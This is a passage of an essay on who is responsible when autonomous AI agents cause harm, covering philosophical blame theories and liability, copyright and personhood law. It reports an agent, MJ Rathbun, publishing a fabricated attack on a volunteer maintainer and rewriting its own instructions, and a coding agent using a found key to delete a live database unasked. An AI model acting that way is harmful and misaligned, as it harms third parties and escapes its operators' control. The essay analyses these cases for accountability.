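Sparrow's conclusion that using the weapon is wrong makes it harder to defend his premise that the officer is not responsible for the killings. If he is right, an officer who knows that using the weapon is wrong and does so anyway is blameworthy. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for taking a risk and not for the killings, but this works only if blame for taking a risk does not extend to the resulting harm.

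### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be unable to control the car at that moment. People still blame him for the injury because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame tracing. It conflicts with an assumption behind Matthias's fairness premise, that people must have knowledge and control at the time of the harm to be held responsible. The museum agent's operator had full control over whether to start it and whether to let it publish unchecked.

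Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter and notes that there may have been no safer system to sell. The museum, however, could have run the same agent more safely by holding its pages for approval.

Tracing requires that the earlier decision caused the harm, that the person was at fault in making it, and that they could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Manuel Vargas examined the foresight requirement in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) through the case of Jeff, who deliberately makes himself obnoxious as a teenager because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees callously without realizing it. People blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals.

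How much an operator can foresee depends on how one describes the harm. The museum's operator could not have foreseen an accusation about this painting, but could have foreseen that the agent would sooner or later publish something false about a living person. Suppose the agent publishes 50 pages a week, and each page independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a damaging falsehood. The chance of at least one such page in a year is

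1 − 0.999<sup>2600</sup> ≈ 0.93

Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this kind does not help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. He is right that such knowledge cannot identify in advance which page will be false, but an operator does not need to know that to decide whether to require approval.

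Tracing blame to an earlier decision fails when that decision was reasonable. If the operator tested the agent carefully and arranged to hold back every page that named a living person, but a fault nobody could have found let one through, there is no earlier wrong to trace the blame to.

### Failing to watch or stop the system

The operator may also be at fault for what they failed to do during the run. People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person in their position would, even if they never think of the danger. For example, a parent who leaves a toddler beside a pond can be to blame without having thought about the water.

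A person can be charged with negligence even if the machine is unpredictable. The charge applies where, contrary to Matthias's supervision premise, someone could have kept watch, and it depends on the part of the knowledge condition that covers what a person should have known.

Matthias's examples are cases where supervision is difficult. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is useful because no specialist is there to check it, and nobody could direct 16 lifts in a 90-floor building in real time. But a page about a painting on a museum's website can wait until morning, so an operator who cannot read as fast as the agent writes can make the agent wait. Operators are not excused for failing to supervise a system when supervision is impossible only because of how they set it up.

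It is less clear how much checking is reasonable. Reading every line removes much of the benefit of an unattended system, and a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless pages may stop reading them. Checking only the pages that make claims about living people would be a sensible compromise. If an operator did this and a harmful page was still published, a charge of negligence would fail.

### Taking responsibility without fault

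Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and people would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. He may want to do something for the family even though nobody blames him. A careful operator could likewise apologise to the donor, explain what happened and correct the record.

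In a 2015 article on military robots, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a robot does, even if only that agreement connects the person to the act.

Under these proposals, someone can be responsible even if nobody met the conditions for blame, because people can take responsibility on. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation to perform a task, from backward-looking responsibility for how something turned out. An officer can accept an obligation to investigate, apologise and compensate. But accepting blame in advance doesn't make the officer blameworthy, just as offering to take the blame for a colleague's theft doesn't make someone guilty of it.

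The reply also fails if nobody volunteers. Operators arguably have a duty to come forward, because they chose to expose other people to a risk for their own benefit. That duty seems to cover explanations and repairs, but it does not justify resentment towards an operator who took every reasonable precaution.

### Tigard's denial that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the debate over responsibility gaps relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. He draws on David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of it: an act may reflect someone's character, someone may owe reasons for it, or someone may be a suitable target for anger and sanctions. One kind can be present when another is missing. Tigard also thinks the practices of holding someone responsible are flexible enough to include machines, for example when people demand an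 explanation from a system or correct its behaviour.

He therefore denies that Matthias's fairness premise applies to every kind of responsibility. He also rejects Sparrow's assumption that a machine cannot be responsible in any sense if it cannot suffer.

Tigard's distinctions are effective against the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense. After the forgery page, the operator can give the donor an explanation even if not at fault, and an engineer can correct the agent. However, Matthias could accept all this and still say that nobody is to blame, since correcting the museum agent is not the same as blaming it.

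A defender of Tigard could respond that blame is inappropriate when nobody was at fault, so none is missing. This is convincing for the stranded executive but less so for the surrendering soldiers, because the weapon killed them deliberately and a human who did the same would be a murderer.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The case of MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, shows how these replies apply to real decisions. Shambaugh is a volunteer on Matplotlib, charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Because AI tools had produced a surge of poor contributions, the project required all new code to involve a person who could show that they understood it. The agent had also picked a task that Shambaugh had written up as practice for beginners, and he closed its request to contribute code.

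The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the article to 11 February. Shambaugh recounts on his site, The Shamblog, that the agent accused him of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by AI. It drew on his past contributions and personal information from the internet, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

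Shambaugh then collected the public record of the agent's actions on GitHub. According to The Shamblog, the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The code request and the apology also fell within this period. When the anonymous operator came forward, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

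#### The instructions and the operator's account

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh reproduces the version that the operator sent him. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions. Its instructions were to champion free speech, not to "stand down" when right, and not to be intimidated by humans or AI. It also barred the agent, in cruder words, from being obnoxious or leaking private information, and called everything else "fair game". It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

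The operator admits to giving the agent very little supervision. They assigned it to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, and had it write a blog so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the criticism, according to the operator, they told it only to act more professionally.

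The operator probably left out a "not" in one line of this account, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, the line is an admission, but it stands between two denials.

#### What is known and what is inferred

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent's account published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of activity | Public GitHub records |
| No person directed every step of the run | A strong inference from the length and regularity of the activity |
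| The operator did not order or read the attack | The operator's word, with some indirect support |
| The published instructions were in force that night | The operator's version and one the agent posted match, except that the agent's lacks the last few lines |
| The instructions led to the attack | An inference from their content |

The 59 hours of activity show that nobody was typing every command, but the operator could still have sent a single message before the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one well-informed person's estimates. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that it would be trivial to prompt one to do it.

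The agent's own statements do not settle the matter. It wrote that its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but this does not match the one remark the operator reports. It also claimed to have deployed itself.

It is also unclear who wrote the most combative instructions. OpenClaw lets agents edit SOUL.md, and the operator says they do not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others resemble AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added to them.

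### The operator's four choices

The operator started the agent, gave it instructions, did not watch it closely and did not stop it after the attack. The case for blaming the operator is different for each of these.

#### Starting the agent

Tracing gives only limited support for blaming the operator for starting the agent. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory, so the operator had little reason to expect one. The operator could much more easily have foreseen that an unsupervised agent would waste volunteers' time or publish something false about them. The operator was also experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part.

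Holloran does nothing wrong when he starts coding sessions every day, because they work on his own projects and he reviews the changes. So the fault was in starting an agent that could post publicly about other people without review.

#### Writing its instructions

If the operator wrote the combative lines, the tracing argument for blame is stronger. Someone who tells an agent to push back against people and gives it a blog can foresee a public quarrel. They may not foresee research into a volunteer's personal life, but that is a more extreme version of the same kind of harm.

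If the agent added the lines itself, the operator did not choose them, and the charge is negligence for letting the agent rewrite its own personality and not tracking the changes. The instructions in SOUL.md required the agent to tell its user about any edits, but relying on that notice is a weak precaution when the agent writes both the edits and the notice.

If the operator ordered the attack, there is no responsibility gap. Someone who uses an agent to harass a person is to blame in the same way as someone who sends abusive letters.

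#### Not watching it

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a case in which events moved faster than human oversight could, which was true only because the operator had allowed the agent to publish immediately. Nobody could watch an agent for 59 hours without sleeping, which seems to support Matthias's supervision premise, but the operator could have let it write code all night and held its blog posts for a daily check, much as the Salesforce system's user checked on it once a day.

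The messages strengthen the charge of negligence because they show that the operator turned down opportunities to supervise the agent. When the agent brought maintainers' comments to the operator, the operator told it not to ask.

#### Not stopping it

The case for blaming the operator is strongest after the attack. Once the operator knew about the article and the criticism, they met even Matthias's strict conditions, because they knew the relevant facts and could have shut the agent down. The operator does not say when the agent's messages about the criticism arrived, so they may have been unaware of the attack for part of the six days, but a person running an experiment on strangers should check on it often enough to find out sooner.

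The operator is to blame for leaving the article up and letting the agent continue, even if the attack itself was unforeseeable. This blame does not extend to the original publication. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it, but this is a guess.

In a GitHub comment, the agent defended its operator by asking what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have taken down the article, withdrawn the agent's access to its accounts or switched it off. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. The agent also argued that a boss who corrects an employee after an offence is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. Most people would hold the second boss less responsible, because a warning beforehand is a sign of care.

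#### Whether the operator took responsibility

Taking responsibility does not depend on which of the four choices was wrong. The operator explained the set-up and shared the instructions, which gave Shambaugh part of the answer he was owed. The apology was weaker because, according to The Decoder, it began, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", although the harm was already plain. The operator also stayed anonymous, perhaps for fear of online abuse, so nobody could question them further or ask them to make amends.

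On Tigard's view, the operator was partly answerable, even though nobody could impose a sanction without knowing who the operator was. That inability to impose a sanction is a practical failure, not a responsibility gap, just as a burglar who escapes is still to blame for the burglary.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree, arguing that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement itself changes. They turned their theory into 20 diagnostic questions, and in the OpenClaw case they found 17 of the conditions they associate with unaccountability. Among other things, they argue that the agent had an identity that could pass as human and was the only visible actor, so observers had no basis for attributing the attack to anyone else.

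This is partly right, since anyone can run OpenClaw without registering. But Shambaugh says in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026) that the agent's website identified it as an AI. He also publicly asked whoever had deployed it to get in touch. He therefore had good reason to think that a person was responsible, even though he could not find out who.

### Operator, model developer and software maker

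Other people's decisions mattered as well as the operator's. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a user asks an agent to organise project materials and send an update, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong group. The cause could be the vague request, the agent's plan, an add-on that retrieved the documents, or settings that allowed the message to go out. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases like this, where so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible.

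Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases responsibility on who could have refused. The model does not have to respond to a prompt, and the agent software does not have to carry out what the model proposes. The owner does not have to use either, and so has ultimate responsibility. Burgess adds that evidence of negligence can change how responsibility is divided.

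This is a good way to find the points at which someone could have prevented a harm, but for moral blame it has to lead back to people. A harness that carries out every request is following rules that a programmer wrote, so the programmer is the person to ask about them. The table applies the control and knowledge conditions to the people behind each part.

| Party | What they could control | What they could know |
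|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's access, instructions and approvals, and whether it kept running | That it was dealing with strangers in public and, later, that it had attacked one |
| Model developer | What the model learned to refuse and, if the model ran on the developer's servers, who could use it | The model's general tendencies and its own share of the agent's activity |
| Maker of the agent software | The default instructions, warnings and safeguards | How the software tends to behave, but not what each copy is doing |

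The operator had the most control and the most specific knowledge. Outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack, so they have no basis for blaming a particular developer. Shambaugh says on The Shamblog that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked directly on their own websites. If a model that would refuse there wrote the attack when an agent loop called it, its developer may have tested it too narrowly. By switching between providers, the operator also made it harder for any one of them to notice a problem.

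OpenClaw's makers supplied a default personality file that contained the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and invited the agent to revise it. They could foresee that some agents would change in unwelcome ways, so they bear some responsibility for that design. They could not have stopped this agent, though, because it ran on the operator's machine. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, but whatever its legal effect, a disclaimer can't remove moral responsibility for a careless design.

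More than one of these people can be fully to blame. If two people each leave a gate open and a horse escapes through both gates, each may be fully to blame for their own carelessness. Likewise, neither a developer's poor safeguards nor an operator's neglect of the agent excuses the other person.

Responsibility is harder to divide if an agent keeps running after its operator is no longer involved. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some autonomous agents may have no human operator behind them, and that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any effect. If the museum closed and the agent kept running on a prepaid account, nobody would be left to watch it. Whoever set it up without an end date could still be blamed, if doing so was careless at the time.

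### Credit for good outputs

Suppose the museum agent compares two letters in the archive one night and works out who painted an unsigned portrait. The operator is asleep, as on the night of the forgery page. If the operator can be to blame for the false accusation because they started the agent, it might seem that they should also get credit for the discovery.

Credit and blame both depend partly on what a person contributed and what they could expect to follow from it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* notes that someone can cause a success without deserving praise, or a failure without deserving blame. Alpöge deserves credit for steering Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He would deserve much less if he had only told it to prove something famous.

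However, while an operator who negligently fails to check the agent's pages can be to blame for a false one, that failure cannot earn them praise for a good one. People owe others reasonable care and can fail in that duty by doing nothing, but praise for a discovery usually requires having used skill or judgement in making it.

Foresight also counts differently for blame and credit. An operator who knows that the agent will eventually publish something false about somebody can be blamed for not taking precautions. But if the agent works out who painted a picture, an operator who merely hoped it would eventually discover something interesting did not help make that identification. The operator deserves credit for setting up a productive system, just as a patron deserves credit for funding an expedition but not for what the explorers find.

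Taking responsibility without fault does not carry over to credit for discoveries either. An operator can generously apologise for an accident they could not have prevented, but it would be dishonest to accept a prize for work they did not do. If no one used much judgement in making a discovery, no one may deserve full credit for it. This "credit gap" is less troubling than a responsibility gap because a good discovery leaves no victim who is owed an apology.

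MJ Rathbun's operator hoped to show that an agent could improve scientific software. If Matplotlib had accepted the agent's code, the operator could fairly have claimed credit for the set-up, though not for the programming. But however tempting it is to claim a system's successes and disown its failures, anyone who takes credit for how they set up an agent and what they told it to do has to accept that the same choices can make them to blame when it harms someone.

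## Liability and authorship in law

If the donor sues over the forgery page, a court will have to decide who pays her, even if philosophers never agree on whether the museum agent acted. It can do so without examining the agent's intentions, because the main grounds of liability concern how careful people were, what they sold, whom they employed and what they knew. The question in copyright law is likewise whether the agent's writing has a human author, or someone whom a statute treats as its author.

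### Employees, tools and Air Canada's chatbot

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. The doctrine seems to suit an AI system that works through the night for a museum, but it requires a second person who did wrong, and courts do not treat an AI system as a person.

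In law, an "agent" is a person with authority to act for someone else, a meaning that differs from those in engineering and philosophy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the operator used the museum agent to publish the forgery page, much as they might have used a printing press.

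Whether an AI is treated as an employee or a tool matters because employers are not usually liable for what employees do outside their duties. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislature, raises the possibility that the owner of a rogue AI could claim the AI had acted outside its duties, an argument that someone using a tool cannot make.

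The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

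The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own negligence because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply easily to a museum's website.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and thereby caused the injury. A court can decide these questions without determining what went on inside a machine.

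*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, the agent had trouble with a password or similar credential, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Nobody had asked for the deletion. A court considering negligence would look at earlier human decisions, such as leaving a key that could delete the volume where the agent could read it.

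Foreseeability is harder to establish when a system's outputs surprise its operator, but courts do not require anyone to foresee an accident in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the museum's operator could be liable without having foreseen an accusation about this particular painting.

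The donor would probably sue for defamation, and the degree of fault she must prove would depend on who she is. In the United States, a private person must generally show at least negligence, so she could rely on the operator's failure to check pages about living people. If she were a senator, she would have to show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That would be much harder to prove because the operator was asleep and had never heard of the painting.

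### Product liability and the new European rules

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. The claim is normally against the manufacturer, so a person injured by an AI system might sue the company that sold it instead of the operator who ran it.

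The European Union has had such rules since 1985. It updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Software already on the market by then remains under the old rules.

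Several provisions suit systems that change while they run. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer may be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it controls the software. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

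However, the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. It contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive does not cover damage to the donor's reputation either, so she would still need another ground for her claim.

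The new rules may not take full effect in every country on the start date. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the full benefit of the new rules.

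In 2025 the Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation to fill the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

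### Barring the defence that the AI acted by itself

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill that created this rule, AB 316, in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as California Civil Code section 1714.46.

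The industry group TechNet told the Assembly that the bill risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later wrote in a joint letter that they accepted the bill's purpose but feared courts might exclude all evidence about an automated system. The final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that changes made in the Senate had ended the opposition.

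If the museum is in California, its operator cannot defend the case by arguing that the agent wrote the forgery page by itself. The operator can still argue that a careful person would not have foreseen the accusation, or that the donor who sent a false certificate was partly at fault. The donor must also prove every element of her claim.

AB 316 may have little practical effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of nobody who had successfully used the defence it bars, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the defence would succeed in California. The law's main use may be to settle one question about causation in advance. Courts sometimes hold that another person's independent act breaks the connection between a defendant's conduct and the harm, much as Hart and Honoré described, and AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI was that other person.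 It is less clear how a judge should treat the argument that a system's behaviour was unforeseeable because it was autonomous, since a defendant can argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable but may not be allowed to give autonomy as the reason.

Congress could also override AB 316. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to displace state laws on AI developers' liability. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August, a 2025 law on intimate images shared without consent. An override limited to developers might leave AB 316 in force against operators.

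### The FTC chairman's remarks and laws that require intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has reached a similar position without a new statute. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also criticised human-like descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson thought existing law should be tried before Congress writes more.

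Ferguson's example fits an agent that follows its operator's instructions, but nobody told the museum agent to call the painting a forgery. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) covers that case better in its summary that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible. This principle is easier to apply in consumer law than elsewhere, because the FTC can usually act against a deceptive business practice without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

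Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies now face a de facto federal standard that requires permanent records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That goes too far, because a chairman's remarks at an event do not bind companies or courts. Such records would still help an operator show that they had taken care, and would have settled much of the uncertainty about who ordered MJ Rathbun's article.

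Some laws depend on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents for this reason. In mid-2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing. Stan (2026) wrote afterwards, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who was liable.

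If a person starts an agent for a harmless purpose and it breaks into a computer, the person did not intend the access, and the agent is not a person to whom the statute applies. A prosecutor might have nobody to charge. The computer's owner could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent, but would have to show who had been careless. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers the remaining gaps in liability especially important for companies that develop models.

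### What the programmer knew

In contract law, when two programs make a deal, a court can look at what the programmer knew, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where another company, B2C2, traded using a program. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written the program to offer the currency ether for about 10 bitcoin each if it could not find enough market data to calculate a price. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with hardly any other offers. Quoine's software then automatically closed some customers' loans by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid about 250 times the normal price. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

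Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it, but no human on either side knew about these trades when the programs made them. The majority therefore asked whether, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, Boonen knew that such an offer would only ever attract a mistaken buyer and meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when data ran out, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades.

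One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have considered how an honest and reasonable trader would react on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate was a mistake. His approach does not require anyone to know about the trades as they happen, so it is easier to apply to a system whose programmer never considered the kind of deal it made.

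The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. But the approach worked because Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. A language model that always takes the likeliest token is also deterministic, yet nobody knows beforehand what it will write. The museum agent, rather than a person, wrote the rule about gifts without purchase records. If the agent used that rule to agree a price for a painting, a court following the majority might find no relevant human knowledge, unless the operator had read the notes.

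### Copyright without a human author

In the United States, a work needs a human author to be protected by copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had generated. He applied to register it with the machine as its author, and the US Copyright Office refused.

In *Thaler v Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work that listed an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The March 2025 ruling relied on how the Copyright Act describes authors. Under the Act, an author can own property, has a lifespan that determines how long copyright lasts, may leave a widow or widower, and can sign a transfer of rights. The Act also mentions machines, but only as tools that people use. The judges did not need to decide whether the Creativity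 Machine was creative. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the ruling in place.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The judges did not consider this argument because he had not properly raised it before the Copyright Office. They therefore decided that a machine cannot be the author of a work, but they did not decide how much a person must contribute to be the author.

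In January 2025, the second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the same prompt can produce many different results. The Office reached the same conclusion about users who revise a prompt until they get a good result. A person can still have copyright in their own work that remains recognisable in the output, in their creative changes to the output, or in how they select and arrange it.

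By this standard, nobody owns the text of the forgery page. The operator gave an instruction to keep a website up to date but contributed none of the page's wording. Holloran, who requests features and accepts finished code, may own little of that code unless he rewrites parts of it. An American operator may therefore have to pay damages for a page that anyone is free to copy. These results are compatible because liability for negligence depends on the care a person took, while copyright depends on the expression they contributed.

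### The British rule about arrangements

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. Section 9(3) treats the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken" as the author. Copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work, instead of 70 years from the end of the year in which the author died.

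Under this rule, authorship depends on initiation, in the sense of setting up the system to keep running. If the museum agent's operator made the necessary arrangements, the operator is the page's legal author, even though a timer triggered the session and a year of notes shaped the text. This holds whether the page appeared after a minute or after a year. The statute does not imply that the operator composed the text, since it applies only where no human did.

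It may be hard to decide whose arrangements were necessary. The operator wrote the instruction and switched on the heartbeat, but the model's developer arranged its training. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court considered who was the author of the changing images in a video game of pool. The player's actions helped to produce each image, but the judge held that the player was not an author, because playing contributed no artistic skill or effort. The author was the person who had designed the game's images and written its rules. An operator who gives a general instruction may look a little like the player, while one who designs the agent's files and working methods looks more like the game's designer.

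In December 2024 the government proposed abolishing the rule unless people could show that it was useful, and in March 2026 it again favoured removal in its report on copyright and AI. The rule remains law until Parliament changes the Act. Without it, British law would be much closer to American law on works that no human wrote.

### Who signs a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises a related question about authorship, because Alpöge and Claude both contributed to it. Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof". Mathematicians who work with a model have to decide whether to credit a paper to the model, the company that built it, or only the people involved.

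Copyright cannot settle who should be credited with a proof, because it protects the wording but not the theorem or the method. People who sign a paper indicate that they did the work and will answer for it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, held in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper.

Naming Claude as an author helps readers see where the ideas came from, but they cannot hold it accountable for an error as they could a colleague. A company is a legal person and can issue corrections, although listing it as the author does not show whether anyone there understands the argument. Listing only people ensures that someone is answerable, but it may credit them with ideas they did not have. A paper could avoid most of these problems by naming the people who vouch for it and separately describing what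 the model contributed. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks the main contributor deserves the credit, even if it is a model.

### Whether an AI system should have legal standing

Legal standing, in the broad sense used in this debate, means being able to hold legal rights or duties, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Something can have some of these rights and duties without having a mind. A company can own a building, and under maritime law a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself and have a court sell it. Giving an AI system limited standing would therefore not require deciding that it has intentions.

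One argument for giving AI systems legal personhood is that victims need someone to sue when they cannot find a responsible person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that an AI system with goals of its own might have little reason to cooperate with people who can switch it off at any time. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would gain from cooperating and would have something to lose. This argument depends on the system having fairly stable goals and on the law being able to tell one system from another. With Yonathan Arbel, they later proposed a special kind of company, run by AIs,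 to solve the problem of telling systems apart.

The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that people could use its status to shield themselves from liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who profit from AI might escape liability for the harm it does. Suppose the museum agent were a legal person with £5,000 in its account, and a court awarded the donor £50,000. If she could sue only the agent, £45,000 of the award would go unpaid and the museum would owe her nothing. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have had a similar effect.

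Requiring each AI person to carry enough insurance would protect the donor, but lawmakers could equally require the operator to insure the system, as they require drivers to insure cars, without making the system a legal person. Personhood also isn't needed to deter the operator, who already has money to lose. The argument for personhood is stronger when a system has no operator whom a court can reach. Regardless, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

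*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard proposal that would base liability on ownership alone. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain would adapt medieval English law about dogs and wild animals, classifying a system by how risky it is and whether anyone is accountable for it.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
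| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a freely available model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

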